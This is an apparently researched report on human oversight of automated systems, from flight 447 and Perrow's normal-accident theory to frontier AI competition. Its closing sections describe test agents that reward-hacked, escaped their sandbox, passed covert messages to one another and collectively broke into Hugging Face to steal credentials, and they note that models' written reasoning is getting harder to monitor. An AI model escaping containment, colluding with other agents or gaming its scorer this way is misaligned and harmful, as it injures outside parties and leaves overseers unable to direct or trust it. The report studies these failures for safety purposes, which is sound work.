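The investigators examined more than a dozen earlier cases in which similar Airbus aircraft had lost their speed readings at cruising altitude, as flight 447 did, and every crew landed safely. Poor preparation made a disaster on flight 447 more likely, but not inevitable.

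### Experiments on automation bias

Experiments can show how often people accept a machine's mistakes, which accident reports cannot do because nobody investigates the flights on which people catch them. One of the best-known experiments is "Does automation bias decision-making?", published by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick in 1999. Students in a simulated flight task had to respond to changes on a set of gauges, which were always accurate. Some also had a computer aid that told them when to respond and was usually right.

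When the aid failed to mention an event, the students who had it responded correctly 59 per cent of the time, compared with 97 per cent for students without an aid. When the aid recommended an action that the gauges contradicted, students followed it about 65 per cent of the time, even though the researchers had told them that the gauges were fully reliable. In an earlier simulator study, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues found similar mistakes among professional pilots.

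People may still miss fewer events with the aid than without it. Suppose they respond to every event it flags, miss 41 per cent of those it does not flag, and would miss 3 per cent of all events without it. They then do better with the aid as long as it misses less than about 7 per cent of events (0.03/0.41). But every event they miss is one the aid has also missed, so the human check adds much less than it seems to. Wrong recommendations would make the comparison worse for the aid.

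Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested a military task on a much larger scale in "Bending the Automation Bias Curve" (2024). They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft. Participants gave an answer, received advice from either a human analyst or an AI, and could then change their answer. People who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those who knew a little were the most likely to rely on it too much, and the tendency levelled off among those who knew most. The difficulty of the task, participants' self-confidence and the description of the adviser's competence also affected the results.

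A short course on AI might therefore make some people worse supervisors, but Horowitz and Kahn's study cannot establish this. It did not assign knowledge at random, so people who know a little about AI may differ in other ways too. The participants were also members of the public at a computer, who risked nothing by being wrong.

A 2025 trial in Pakistan by Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues tested 44 doctors who had completed 20 hours of training in using AI. Each diagnosed patients in six written cases and could consult advice from ChatGPT. For half the doctors, the researchers deliberately put errors into the advice for three of the six cases. These doctors scored 73.3 per cent on average, against 84.9 per cent for those whose advice was correct, a difference of 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment. If the whole difference came from the three altered cases, the doctors scored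 about 28 points lower on those.

The trial had no group without AI, so it can't show how much of the difference between its groups came from the harm of bad advice and how much from the loss of good advice. It also had no untrained group, so the training may have helped, but it did not make these doctors immune to bad advice. The model, GPT-4o, is older and weaker than the best models of 2026. A better model would make fewer mistakes, but its users would then have fewer chances to learn that they should check it.

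### When people do stop the machine

People have also stopped dangerous machine errors, as Petrov did in 1983 and the off-duty pilot did on the Lion Air flight before the first 737 MAX crash. In October 2008, a faulty unit on Qantas flight 72, an Airbus A330, sent false data to the flight computers, which suddenly pushed the nose down twice. More than 100 people were injured, but the pilots regained control each time and landed in Western Australia.

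Such rescues may depend on who happens to be on duty. A book extract in Engadget's *Hitting the Books* reports that Petrov, the only officer at his post with a civilian education, thought most of his colleagues would have trusted the warning. To get this kind of judgement more reliably, an organisation can change its training, its equipment or the authority it gives people.

The evidence on training is mixed. Skitka, Mosier and colleagues found in 2000 that teaching people about automation bias made them less likely to follow a wrong recommendation, but no more likely to notice an event the automated aid had missed. Adding a second crew member did not help with either problem. Hawley recommends practice on difficult cases in which the machine is wrong. After 2003, the Army added such cases and taught crews to question the computer's classifications. But it did not lengthen the training much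 and still moved people to other jobs before they became expert. In later tests, crews facing a situation they had not practised made the same kinds of mistake.

Better displays and controls would address the specific confusions on the *Vincennes*, the *McCain* and flight 447. Keeping them in place is also easier than keeping a crew alert, because a good display still works when the operator is tired. The evidence for them is mostly investigators' judgements about what would have helped, and nobody has rerun the accidents with different equipment.

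Holding supervisors accountable can reduce their errors, but it does not give them the information or time they need to intervene. In another experiment published in 2000, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that people made fewer automation errors when they had to answer for their accuracy or overall performance. After the second Patriot accident, an Army board recommended a reprimand for the officer because he had not aborted the missile in flight. Hawley thought this unfair, since the crews had done what the Army had trained them to do.

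Adding human control can also make results worse. Hawley still supports highly automated defences against large missile attacks, because people who had to approve every shot would be overwhelmed. Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone (2024) combined the results of 106 experiments, mostly on civilian tasks, and found that people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone. The combination tended to beat both when the person was better than the AI, but adding the person tended to lower the results when the AI was better. A competitor whose machine outperforms its staff therefore has a reason to remove the human reviewer, even if the reviewer costs nothing. Average results will look better without the reviewer, but they may include too few of the rare, severe errors the reviewer was there to catch.

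## Whether complex systems can be kept under control

Better training, clearer displays and a second sensor each remove a particular weakness. For about 40 years, researchers have disagreed about whether any organisation can combine enough of these improvements to run a complex, fast system safely. Charles Perrow, the sociologist who described interactive complexity, thought there were some systems that no organisation could run safely.

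### Perrow's theory of normal accidents

Perrow developed his theory from the accident at Three Mile Island, a nuclear power station in Pennsylvania, on 28 March 1979. The pumps that supplied cooling water stopped. Backup pumps started, but maintenance workers had left the valves in their pipes closed. A relief valve then opened as designed but stuck open. The operators believed it had shut because its light in the control room went out, but the light showed only that the system had sent the signal to shut it. Another instrument suggested that the reactor held too much water when it was losing water, so the operators cut back the emergency supply. They took more than two hours to stop the leak, and about half the core melted.

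His argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. In a complex system, small failures combine in ways nobody planned for. The people closest to the machine therefore need the discretion to investigate, improvise and depart from procedures.
2. In a tightly coupled system, they have no time for this. They must immediately carry out steps that a central authority has worked out and drilled in advance.
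3. An organisation cannot train people to obey without question and also to think for themselves.
4. A system that is both complex and tightly coupled will therefore sometimes fail in a way that its organisation cannot handle.

Perrow called such accidents "normal" because they follow from the nature of the system, not because they happen often.

Suppose a plant has 100 emergencies, of which its planners foresaw 90. In 30 per cent of both the foreseen and the unforeseen ones, operators have less than a minute to act. Operators who only follow drills fail in the 10 unforeseen emergencies, and those who only improvise fail in the 30 fast ones. An organisation that could switch between the two styles would fail only in the 3 that are both unforeseen and fast. So if Perrow is wrong about the third premise, there would still be some accidents, but far fewer of them.

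The theory applies even without a rival, but a race can make more emergencies both unforeseen and fast. If both shares double, to 20 and 60 per cent, the number of emergencies that even the flexible organisation cannot handle rises from 3 to 12.

Perrow did not expect safety devices to solve the problem, since each is another part that can interact with the rest. He wanted countries to abandon nuclear power and nuclear weapons because he thought their benefits did not justify the harm their accidents could do. But he would have kept airliners and chemical plants and made them safer.

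### Autonomous weapons

Scharre's *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (2016) applied the theory to weapons that would select and attack targets on their own. He defined effective control as the ability to predict what the system will do and to correct it when it does something else. The harm from a failure then depends on how dangerous the task is and how long a person needs to intervene.

Suppose a faulty weapon attacks a wrong target every 20 seconds and its commander needs five minutes to stop it. It makes 15 wrong attacks in that time. If a person had to approve each attack, and saw the result of the first mistake before approving another, the weapon would make only one. An army may own 100 copies with the same software and therefore the same fault. Together they would make 1,500 wrong attacks without approval, or 100 with it. Scharre called the worst case mass fratricide, in which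 large numbers of weapons attack their own side at once.

This is a better argument for human approval than the claim that people catch a machine's mistakes. Supervisors often miss the first error, as the Patriot crews did, but they can still prevent later ones.

Scharre conceded that people also make errors in war, that automation often makes fewer, and that autonomous weapons hardly existed when he wrote. His evidence therefore came mostly from other systems. He also argued that failures in complex systems are inevitable over a long enough time. That is true but of little use to a commander without an estimate of how likely failure is in a given period. A system with a 1 per cent chance of a disaster each year has a 63 per cent chance of one within a century. If the yearly chance is 0.01 per cent, the chance over a century is about 1 per cent. Both disasters are inevitable eventually, but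 most people would accept the second risk much more readily. Perrow's theory has the same gap, because it does not predict how often normal accidents will happen.

### Organisations that rarely fail

In the 1980s, Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin, Karlene Roberts and others at the University of California, Berkeley, studied high-reliability organisations, which run hazardous, complex systems for long periods with very few serious accidents. The existence of such organisations contradicts Perrow's third premise. The group's main examples were American air traffic control, a California electricity company and two nuclear-powered aircraft carriers, USS *Carl Vinson* and USS *Enterprise*.

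An aircraft carrier launches and lands jets on a short, crowded deck, among fuel and bombs. Its crew members are often about 20 years old and soon move to other jobs. Most of the time, officers give orders and sailors follow detailed procedures. But when flying gets busy, whoever knows most about a problem makes the decisions, whatever their rank. Even the most junior sailor on deck may stop a landing. In one often-told case, a sailor on the *Carl Vinson* reported that he had lost a tool on the deck, where a jet engine could have sucked it in. The ship sent its airborne planes to land elsewhere until the crew found the tool, and the next day his superiors praised him in a ceremony.

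Air traffic controllers also change how they work under pressure. When a controller has too many aircraft to handle, colleagues gather behind that controller to watch for conflicts. Supervisors can hold flights on the ground or space them further apart, which gives everyone more time.

These studies are good evidence against the third premise, because the same people both followed drills and used their own judgement. They are weaker evidence that any organisation could do this with any technology. A sailor who is unsure can stop a landing because the pilot can usually fly round and try again, but a missile crew under attack has no response that is always safe.

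The Berkeley group also chose organisations with good records, so it could not tell whether organisations with bad records had many of the same habits. The carriers had taken a long time to achieve their good record. In 1954, American naval aviation lost 776 aircraft and 535 people. In 1969, a fire on the *Enterprise* killed 28 people after exhaust from an engine-starting unit overheated a rocket on deck. The Navy learned from thousands of accidents before researchers came aboard to study its reliability, and most of those accidents were small enough that the Navy could continue flying the next day.

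### Sagan's test on nuclear weapons

Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford, tested the two theories against each other in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). He chose American nuclear weapons because they seemed to favour the high-reliability view. Leaders cared greatly about preventing an accident, the armed forces had money for backups, and crews were disciplined and isolated from outside distractions. Finding many dangerous surprises in the safety record despite these advantages would be strong evidence for Perrow's theory.

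Sagan found many close calls with nuclear weapons. On the night of 25 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, a guard at a base in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at a figure climbing the fence, probably a bear, and set off a sabotage alarm that also rang at other bases. At Volk Field in Wisconsin, faulty wiring set off the wrong alarm, the one that ordered nuclear-armed fighters to take off. The pilots knew that there would be no drills during the crisis, so they believed a war had started. An officer drove onto the runway, flashing his lights, to stop them.

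In another case, the United States kept a B-52 bomber flying near its early-warning radar at Thule, Greenland, as a backup, so that the crew could report whether a loss of contact with the base meant an attack. In January 1968, one of these bombers caught fire and crashed a few miles from the base with four hydrogen bombs on board. There was no nuclear explosion, but one could have destroyed both the radar and the bomber whose crew was supposed to report what had happened, and officers in the United States might have concluded that the Soviet Union had attacked.

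Sagan also found that commands often learned little from such events. Officers had reasons to hide them or to present them as proof that the safeguards worked. He concluded that Perrow's theory fitted the history better, though he had expected the opposite.

La Porte objected that the Berkeley group had never claimed organisations could be perfect. The United States has never had an accidental nuclear war, but that record is too short to settle the dispute. The United States and the Soviet Union, later Russia, have both had nuclear weapons for 77 years, and the 3/n rule for tests without a failure gives an upper bound of about 4 per cent a year for the risk of such a war. The history is consistent with a yearly risk of 4 per cent, which would leave less than a 2 per cent chance of avoiding one for a century, and with a risk of 0.01 per cent, which would leave a 99 per cent chance. Sagan's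 close calls are therefore better evidence than the absence of a war. In those incidents, safeguards interacted in unforeseen ways, and people usually had some other means of catching the error.

### Whether anyone can measure complexity

The Australian sociologist Andrew Hopkins complained in 1999 that Perrow had given no way to measure complexity or coupling, and that his theory applied to only a small share of accidents. Hopkins doubted that it applied even to Three Mile Island. In September 1977, the same kind of valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse reactor in Ohio, and its operators had made the same mistake with the emergency water. That reactor was running at low power and came to no harm. An engineer at the company that had built both reactors warned his colleagues but, as at Dhahran, the warning did not reach the people who needed it. The company sent Three Mile Island no new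 instructions in the 18 months before the accident there.

Nancy Leveson and three colleagues criticised both theories in 2009. They argued that complexity and coupling are not fixed properties of a technology, because engineers can reduce them. Air traffic control, for example, is safe partly because its designers divided the sky into sectors and kept aircraft well apart. Perrow's defenders can reply that such a system is no longer tightly coupled, but if they reclassify every safe system in this way, no evidence can count against his theory. Leveson and her colleagues also warned that reliability is not the same as safety. MCAS on the 737 MAX later showed the difference, since it reliably did what its specification required and still contributed to two fatal crashes.

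A few researchers have tried to test the theory statistically. In 2001, Frederick Wolf developed a measure of complexity for American oil refineries and found that the more complex ones had more accidental releases of hazardous chemicals. This supports the claim that complexity goes with accidents, but complex refineries may have more accidents simply because they have more parts, not because the parts interact. If each valve leaks once in 1,000 years on average, a refinery with 1,000 valves will have about one leak a year and a refinery with 3,000 will have about three, even if no valve affects another. A stronger test would measure whether accidents *per part* increase with complexity, and would separate ordinary leaks from accidents in which several failures combined.

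### Software that hears from its users too late

The political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues in *Machine Failing* that both sides in this debate start too late in a system's life. Perrow and the high-reliability researchers studied how organisations run systems already in service, but in his view designers make many of the decisions that matter for safety years earlier. He cites a study of military aviation accidents in which 70 to 90 per cent of safety-relevant decisions came during concept development.

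Armed forces have usually bought software by the waterfall method, in which officials write the requirements, a contractor designs and builds the program, and soldiers or sailors try it near the end. Ding describes three ways this leads to accidents. The contractor may design confusing displays and controls because no future users are involved. The developers do not learn how crews will use the system, as with the Patriot that ran for 100 hours at Dhahran. And by the time users report a danger, changing the design is too expensive. John Hawley told Ding that an early Patriot control was so sensitive that "an insect could land on it" and change the settings. The Army gave soldiers the control anyway because it had already spent so much on it.

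Ding finds the same pattern in the *Vincennes*, Patriot and *McCain* accidents, and compares them with the Kabul airlift of August 2021, where the software's developers worked differently. American and allied forces flew about 124,000 people out of the city in a little over two weeks. The US Air Force planned flights with software from Kessel Run, one of its own units, whose programmers release small changes often and work closely with users. This allowed the programmers to keep adapting the software as the airlift grew. Ding takes this as evidence that such methods reduce the risk of accidents.

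A program that schedules flights is not very strong evidence that complex systems can be kept under control, because it does not choose targets and planners can fall back on telephones and whiteboards when it fails. Nobody knows whether older software would have caused an accident in Kabul. The F-35 programme also planned to release new software every six months from 2018, and its testers kept finding faults in functions that had worked before.

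Still, Ding's theory implies that a slow programme can be as dangerous as one hurried by competition if its developers learn slowly from users. Over eight years, a waterfall project may get one round of comments from its users, while a team that shows them a new version every three months gets 32. Haste does the most damage at the end of a slow project, because developers facing a deadline cannot repair faults that users have only just found. But frequent changes to a system already in use weaken the evidence from earlier tests, as explained above, so weapon developers need to get most of these comments in simulators and exercises.

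Competition can also help keep complex systems under control. According to *Machine Failing*, established defence contractors have little reason to give up the waterfall method, since a change might let more open-minded competitors win their contracts. More competition among contractors could push them to abandon that method, so that soldiers' complaints reach programmers sooner, even if competition among states brings deadlines forward.

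### Airliners and submarines

Commercial aviation is the clearest case of a technology becoming safer as it grew more complex. Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra calculated in 2024 that passengers worldwide faced a risk of one death per 350,000 boardings in 1968–77 and one per 13.7 million in 2018–22, about 39 times lower. Airlines competed fiercely on price throughout this period, and their aircraft came to depend on software.

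Regulators make every airline meet the same minimum standards, so no airline can undercut the others by ignoring them. Independent investigators publish the causes of accidents, and competitors that fly the same aircraft make the same repairs. Since 1976, American pilots and controllers have been able to report their mistakes to NASA in confidence, and NASA does not punish them. Because there are millions of flights a year, people can learn from small failures before they combine into a disaster.

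But collecting reports does not help if nobody acts on them. On 29 January 2025, an Army helicopter and a passenger jet collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing all 67 people on board. The NTSB then counted more than 15,000 occasions between October 2021 and December 2024 when helicopters and airliners had come close there. On 85 of them, the two aircraft were less than 1,500 feet apart horizontally and less than 200 feet apart vertically.

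The US Navy made its submarines safer in the middle of the Cold War. The submarine *Thresher* sank on 10 April 1963 with 129 people on board, probably after a pipe joint failed and let in seawater. Within months, the Navy started a programme called SUBSAFE, which covers only the parts that keep water out and those that let the submarine surface if water gets in. For each of these parts, the shipyard must keep physical evidence, such as test results, that it meets its specification. One authority runs the programme, another sets technical standards and a third checks quality, so a manager who is behind schedule cannot waive a standard on their own.

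From 1915 to 1963, the Navy lost 16 submarines to causes other than combat. Since then it has lost one, the *Scorpion*, which sank in 1968 and was not SUBSAFE certified. At the old rate, the Navy would have lost about 21. The comparison is rough because the early submarines were much more primitive. But in 2005, USS *San Francisco* hit an undersea mountain at high speed. One sailor died, but the submarine surfaced and returned to Guam under its own power.

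Rivalry can also weaken a safety programme, as it did with the *Scorpion*. The Navy had postponed much of the submarine's SUBSAFE work because it wanted the vessel back at sea. Experts still disagree about why it sank, so it is unclear whether the work would have saved the 99 people on board. Even when submarines were certified, some of the evidence was false. From 1985 to 2017, a metallurgist at a foundry in Washington state falsified strength tests on steel for submarine hulls, and pleaded guilty in 2021.

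### Locks, a hotline and rules at sea

Nuclear weapons should always work when the president orders their use and never work otherwise, but these two demands conflict. In the late 1950s, American bombs in Europe were sometimes on allied aircraft with only one American soldier guarding them. In June 1962, President Kennedy ordered locks called permissive action links for these weapons. Nobody can arm a locked weapon without a code, and later versions of the lock disable the weapon after several wrong attempts.

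The locks slowed a launch slightly, and commanders who expected to have only minutes to act disliked them. Bruce Blair, a former missile officer, claimed that the Air Force set the codes for its Minuteman missiles to eight zeros until 1977 so that the locks could not cause a delay. The Air Force has denied this. American missile submarines, which might be out of contact in a war, had no comparable device until the 1990s. The United States nevertheless adopted the locks in Europe without waiting for the Soviet Union to do the same, because a stolen or misused bomb would have been a disaster for the Americans too.

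Other measures required both sides to cooperate. During the Cuban missile crisis, American officials took nearly 12 hours to receive and decode one of Nikita Khrushchev's messages. In June 1963, the two governments agreed to set up a direct teleprinter line. It proved useful in June 1967, when Israeli forces attacked the American ship *Liberty* by mistake during the Six-Day War. President Johnson sent aircraft from a carrier to help the ship and used the line to tell Moscow why they were flying, so that Soviet officers would not think the United States was entering the war.

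The two navies were also harassing each other at sea. An American destroyer collided with Soviet warships on two successive days in May 1967. Under the Incidents at Sea agreement of 1972, ships had to keep clear of each other, use agreed signals and not simulate attacks by aiming their guns. Officers from both navies met every year to review complaints. By one American count, serious incidents fell from more than 100 a year in the late 1960s to about 40 in the early 1980s. Relations between the countries improved for part of that time, which may explain some of the fall. In February 1988, with the agreement still in force, two Soviet ships deliberately bumped two American ones in the Black Sea to push them out of waters that the Soviet Union claimed.

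| Measure | Cost in capability | Who was in danger | How people could check compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline safety rules | Some, but similar for every airline | Passengers and crews of all airlines | Inspections and public investigations |
| SUBSAFE | Money and time in the shipyard | The Navy's own crews | Test records and audits |
| Weapon locks | A short delay before use | Both sides | Each side could check only its own weapons |
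| Hotline | Almost none | Both sides | Regular test messages |
| Incidents at Sea agreement | Almost none | Both navies | Each navy could watch the other's ships |

The most consistent feature of these measures is that they required little sacrifice. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, every precaution slows a team down, but a hotline does not slow a missile. When a measure required commanders to give up something they valued, they tended to resist it, as with the locks, or postpone it, as with the *Scorpion*. Danger to both sides mattered when a measure needed a rival's agreement, but a government could build safer submarines or lock its own bombs without that agreement.

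Checking matters for a similar reason. If a captain broke the Incidents at Sea rules, the other navy saw it and could complain at the next annual meeting. The meetings also let the navies learn from minor collisions, as airlines learn from small faults. Nuclear command has had far fewer chances to learn, because a single failure could be catastrophic. All five measures worked at least partly, however, and some measures that failed may have been just as cheap and easy to check.

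### Washington and Beijing on human control

The United States and China have recently tried similar measures for AI. On 16 November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed in Lima that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. They gave up almost nothing, because neither government wanted a machine to make that decision. But compliance would be very hard to check. An inspector who counts missiles cannot see which software the people in charge of them use for advice. A president who has five minutes to approve a recommendation from one warning system would satisfy the statement, even though, as Danzig argued, such approval may add little.

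In September 2026, after AI agents broke into outside computer systems, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to set up a communication channel for AI incidents and a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits. ChinaTechNews's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements, which are nearly the same except that the American one uses Trump's preferred term for AI, "super intelligence" (SI).

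The announcements did not define "incident". An investor quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* asked whether it would include a stolen model or a market crash, and who would staff each end of the line. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the technology analyst Paul Triolo points out that each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents. Without those reports, an official might have nothing to tell the other side. The two governments would then need to agree on a threshold for notification and employ technical staff. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects them to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

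A channel could still be useful before anyone settles all of this. If an American company's agents entered a Chinese power grid by accident, a quick explanation might prevent retaliation, much as Johnson's message did in 1967. But the Soviet Union could watch where the American aircraft flew, whereas China would find it hard to tell an accident from an attack disguised as one.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). In the same interview, he spoke of "major military actions", which is a much narrower promise. A Patriot battery in automatic mode would break the broad promise but perhaps not the narrow one. Because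 speed matters in air defence and autonomy matters for a drone that has lost its radio link, the broad promise would require both armed forces to give up far more than the nuclear statement did.

China's account of the meeting was less specific. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes the state news agency Xinhua as reporting that Xi wanted the two countries to "ensure that AI remains under human control". The United States had not yet published its account when NDTV published *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War*. Bessent insisted that competition would not affect the understanding. The same week, the US government tightened its limits on China's access to advanced AI chips.

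Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin also issued a joint statement that day, which Xinhua published as *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026). They promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks but did not mention AI. Gulf News' *'No winners in nuclear war'* notes that they set no deadline or format for the talks, and that the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals had expired in February.

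Earlier communication lines between the American and Chinese armed forces have failed in crises. After the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, the American defence secretary asked to speak to his Chinese counterpart, who declined.

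## Competition between frontier AI developers

A frontier AI developer is a company that trains the most capable general AI models of its time, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. If the United States and China ever use their new channel for AI incidents, the system at fault will probably belong to one of a handful of these companies. They publish safety policies, and in 2026 OpenAI also published a long report on one of its own accidents, so outsiders can check the steps from competition to loss of control while the technology is still developing. However, much of the evidence comes from the companies themselves, which have products to sell.

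### Safety promises that depend on rivals

According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic promised in its first Responsible Scaling Policy (September 2023) to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger. It dropped that promise in February 2026. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

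In the new version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic points to a collective action problem, in which all developers would gain if they all held back but any developer that held back alone would lose. If one developer paused while others continued, it argues, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. Anthropic now separates what it will do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry. It promises to follow the industry recommendations only when it is confident that other relevant developers are doing the same.

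Anthropic's policy is unusually direct evidence for the first step of the argument, because in it the company states that its willingness to stop depends on its competitors. The same reasoning appears in the model by Armstrong and colleagues, where a leader who becomes more careful lets a less careful team win. But Anthropic added that the situation it feared had not yet arisen, so the policy shows that the company was preparing for competitive pressure, not that it had already given in. A sceptic could add that the explanation is convenient for a company that wants to continue development.

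The new policy relies more on public disclosure. Anthropic publishes safety goals, which it says are not "hard commitments", and reports on the risks of its models every three to six months. The changelog of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists four more revisions by July. Not every revision loosened the policy; in April, for example, Anthropic gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, the power to request outside reviews of the risk reports.

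OpenAI had put a similar condition in its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, saying it might adjust its own requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment, and check that adjusting did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. A company could pass that last check quite easily, because once a rival has released a dangerous product, a second one adds less risk than the first.

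Companies can also shorten testing without changing their policies. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI was giving staff and outside testers only days to examine its newest models, after previously giving them months. People familiar with the tests blamed competitive pressure. One person who had tested GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, said that some dangerous capabilities were discovered only two months into testing. OpenAI replied that it had made its tests more efficient, partly by automating them, and that it had a good balance between speed and thoroughness. Both accounts may be accurate, because automation lets developers check a model's responses to far more questions in a day than people could manage by hand, but mostly for dangers that somebody has already thought of. In 2024, the Washington Post reported a similar complaint from employees, who said that OpenAI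 had squeezed the tests of GPT-4o into a week to meet a launch date. The company denied cutting corners but admitted that the launch had been stressful.

Many specialists believe this pressure is dangerous. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 experts to rate 24 risks from AI. Competition between developers or states ranked among the five most severe. On average, the experts estimated a 16.6 per cent chance that it would cause catastrophic harm within five years, such as more than a million deaths or a loss of more than $100 billion. If governments and companies took practical countermeasures, the estimate for competition fell below 10 per cent, while the estimates for weapons and dangerous capabilities stayed above 10 per cent. The experts therefore seem to regard competition as one of the easier risks to reduce. These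 figures are averages of opinions, and Saeri and colleagues warn against reading them as real-world frequencies.

### Code that people approve but did not write

AI models now write much of the software at the companies that make them. Anthropic's model Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code that the company accepted into its shared programs in May 2026, according to Anthropic's June post *When AI builds itself*. The share was in the low single digits before February 2025. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told investors in April 2025 that well over 30 per cent of the company's new code involved AI suggestions that engineers had accepted.

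The two figures are a year apart and count different things. An engineer who accepts a suggestion has at least had it on screen, but an AI agent can write an entire change before anyone sees it. Neither figure measures how carefully people check the result.

He and colleagues (July 2026) come closer to measuring this. They studied 802 developers whose output doubled. The share of proposed changes that projects accepted (the merge rate) stayed flat, as did the share of accepted changes that somebody later undid (the revert rate). This suggests that the extra code wasn't much worse, because reviewers should otherwise have rejected more of it or developers should have had to undo more of it.

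A flat merge rate is weaker evidence about oversight. Suppose a team used to propose 100 changes a week, merge 90 and later undo 2 per cent of those. It now proposes 200 and merges 180, with the same share undone. Somebody now has to find and undo about four faulty changes a week instead of about two. If the reviewers still have 50 hours a week, they can spend only 15 minutes on each proposed change, down from 30. The merge rate could be flat because they still read everything closely and the code is good, or because they have started approving changes with little scrutiny.

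The revert rate has a similar weakness, because people undo only the faults they notice. An undiscovered security hole doesn't change the rate. Neither rate is a good measure of how changes affect one another, and doubling the number of changes roughly quadruples the number of pairs that could interact.

Developers could also use AI to check the work. Anthropic plans to keep records of all its critical development activity before its models can do the work of large research teams, and to use AI to search those records for problems because no group of people could read them all. But a model may miss mistakes made by another model from the same company. In Knight and Leveson's experiment, programmers who worked separately still made mistakes on the same difficult inputs, and two models from one company have far more in common than two programmers do.

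Competition gives a company a reason to accept more AI-written code and spend less time reviewing it, but nobody has measured whether developers under more pressure review less. AI could also make software simpler. It can write tests and clean up old code, which programmers in a hurry tend to put off. If companies use it that way, competition could add less complexity than it would have without AI.

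### Tests that the models have outgrown

METR, a non-profit research organisation, times skilled people on a set of tasks, gives the same tasks to an AI model, and estimates the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. The estimate for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was at least 16 hours. METR warned in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026) that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

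The method has to find the task length at which a model's success rate falls to half. If the longest tasks in the test take people 16 hours and a model completes 70 per cent of them, its halfway point must be above 16 hours, but the test cannot show whether it is 20 hours or 200. Longer tasks are expensive to make. Timing three people on each of 50 tasks that take 100 hours would need 15,000 hours, or between seven and eight years of one person's work. Competition brings new models sooner, so each test becomes outdated faster, although a single company making equally fast progress would outgrow its tests too.

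Anthropic's policy has the same difficulty, and the company admits that it cannot yet say in much detail which tests will show whether a model has crossed a threshold. One threshold is the ability to compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one year. The surest way to confirm that a model can do this would be to let it try, but the threshold is meant to give warning before that happens. Anthropic therefore asks for a strong argument that a model is safe instead of a fixed list of tests, and concedes that companies may differ greatly on what counts as a good argument.

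Developers can also monitor a model while it works. Many models write out their reasoning step by step before they act, and a second model can read it and raise an alarm. The method is cheap and often revealing, because models have tended to write openly that they are about to cheat. But a supervisor who depends on it knows only what the model writes, just as the crew of a Patriot battery knows only what the system displays. OpenAI has reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra, the flagship model it began to release in September 2026, is harder to monitor.

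### The intrusion into Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing got out of their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. An agent is a copy of a model that works through a task by itself, running commands and reading the results. OpenAI describes the incident in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and a longer technical report. METR and a researcher from Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations, give an outside view of part of the incident in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

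The test measured how well models can turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards because the test cannot measure a model's ability to attack if the model refuses to try. The agents were supposed to work alone and without the internet, but they could all fetch software from one shared internal server.

In May, agents in training runs had already begun leaving notes for one another on that server and had found a way through it to the internet. According to OpenAI's technical report, an internal team noticed some of this in late May. On 27 June, security staff found the agents' activity after an alert, but those on call advised that the test did not need to be stopped. By 4 July, the agents were using the server so heavily that it failed. OpenAI took it offline on 5 July, closed the gaps it had found, and resumed testing on 7 July. By 8 July, agents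 had found a new way to exchange messages.

METR found that over the following days, about 1,200 agents posted more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Between 11 and 13 July, the agents ran their own commands on Hugging Face's servers and obtained passwords and a limited amount of private data. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI connected the attack to its own agents only on 20 July, after an alert the day before, and stopped the tests.

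OpenAI thus lost the ability to predict its agents and, for nearly two weeks, to direct them, though it could still stop them once it knew what was happening. Three days passed between the new messages and the break-in, and another eight before the alert, so speed alone does not explain the loss. As at Knight Capital, people had time to act but did not understand the situation.

OpenAI puts much of the blame on the models' own conduct. Training rewards a model for a high score, and a model can get one by cheating, which researchers call reward hacking. Attempts to probe the test environment became more common during a training run that contributed to the model mainly responsible for the incident, and some earned rewards. That model was also unusually persistent. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test, and METR says some tasks were impossible. Of the tasks that agents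 discussed in their messages during the incident, 93 per cent were among those 198.

The attack did not improve the agents' scores. They had worked out how to produce the answers, but they had read that the scorer would also check their method, which it did not do in OpenAI's version. METR concludes that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked.

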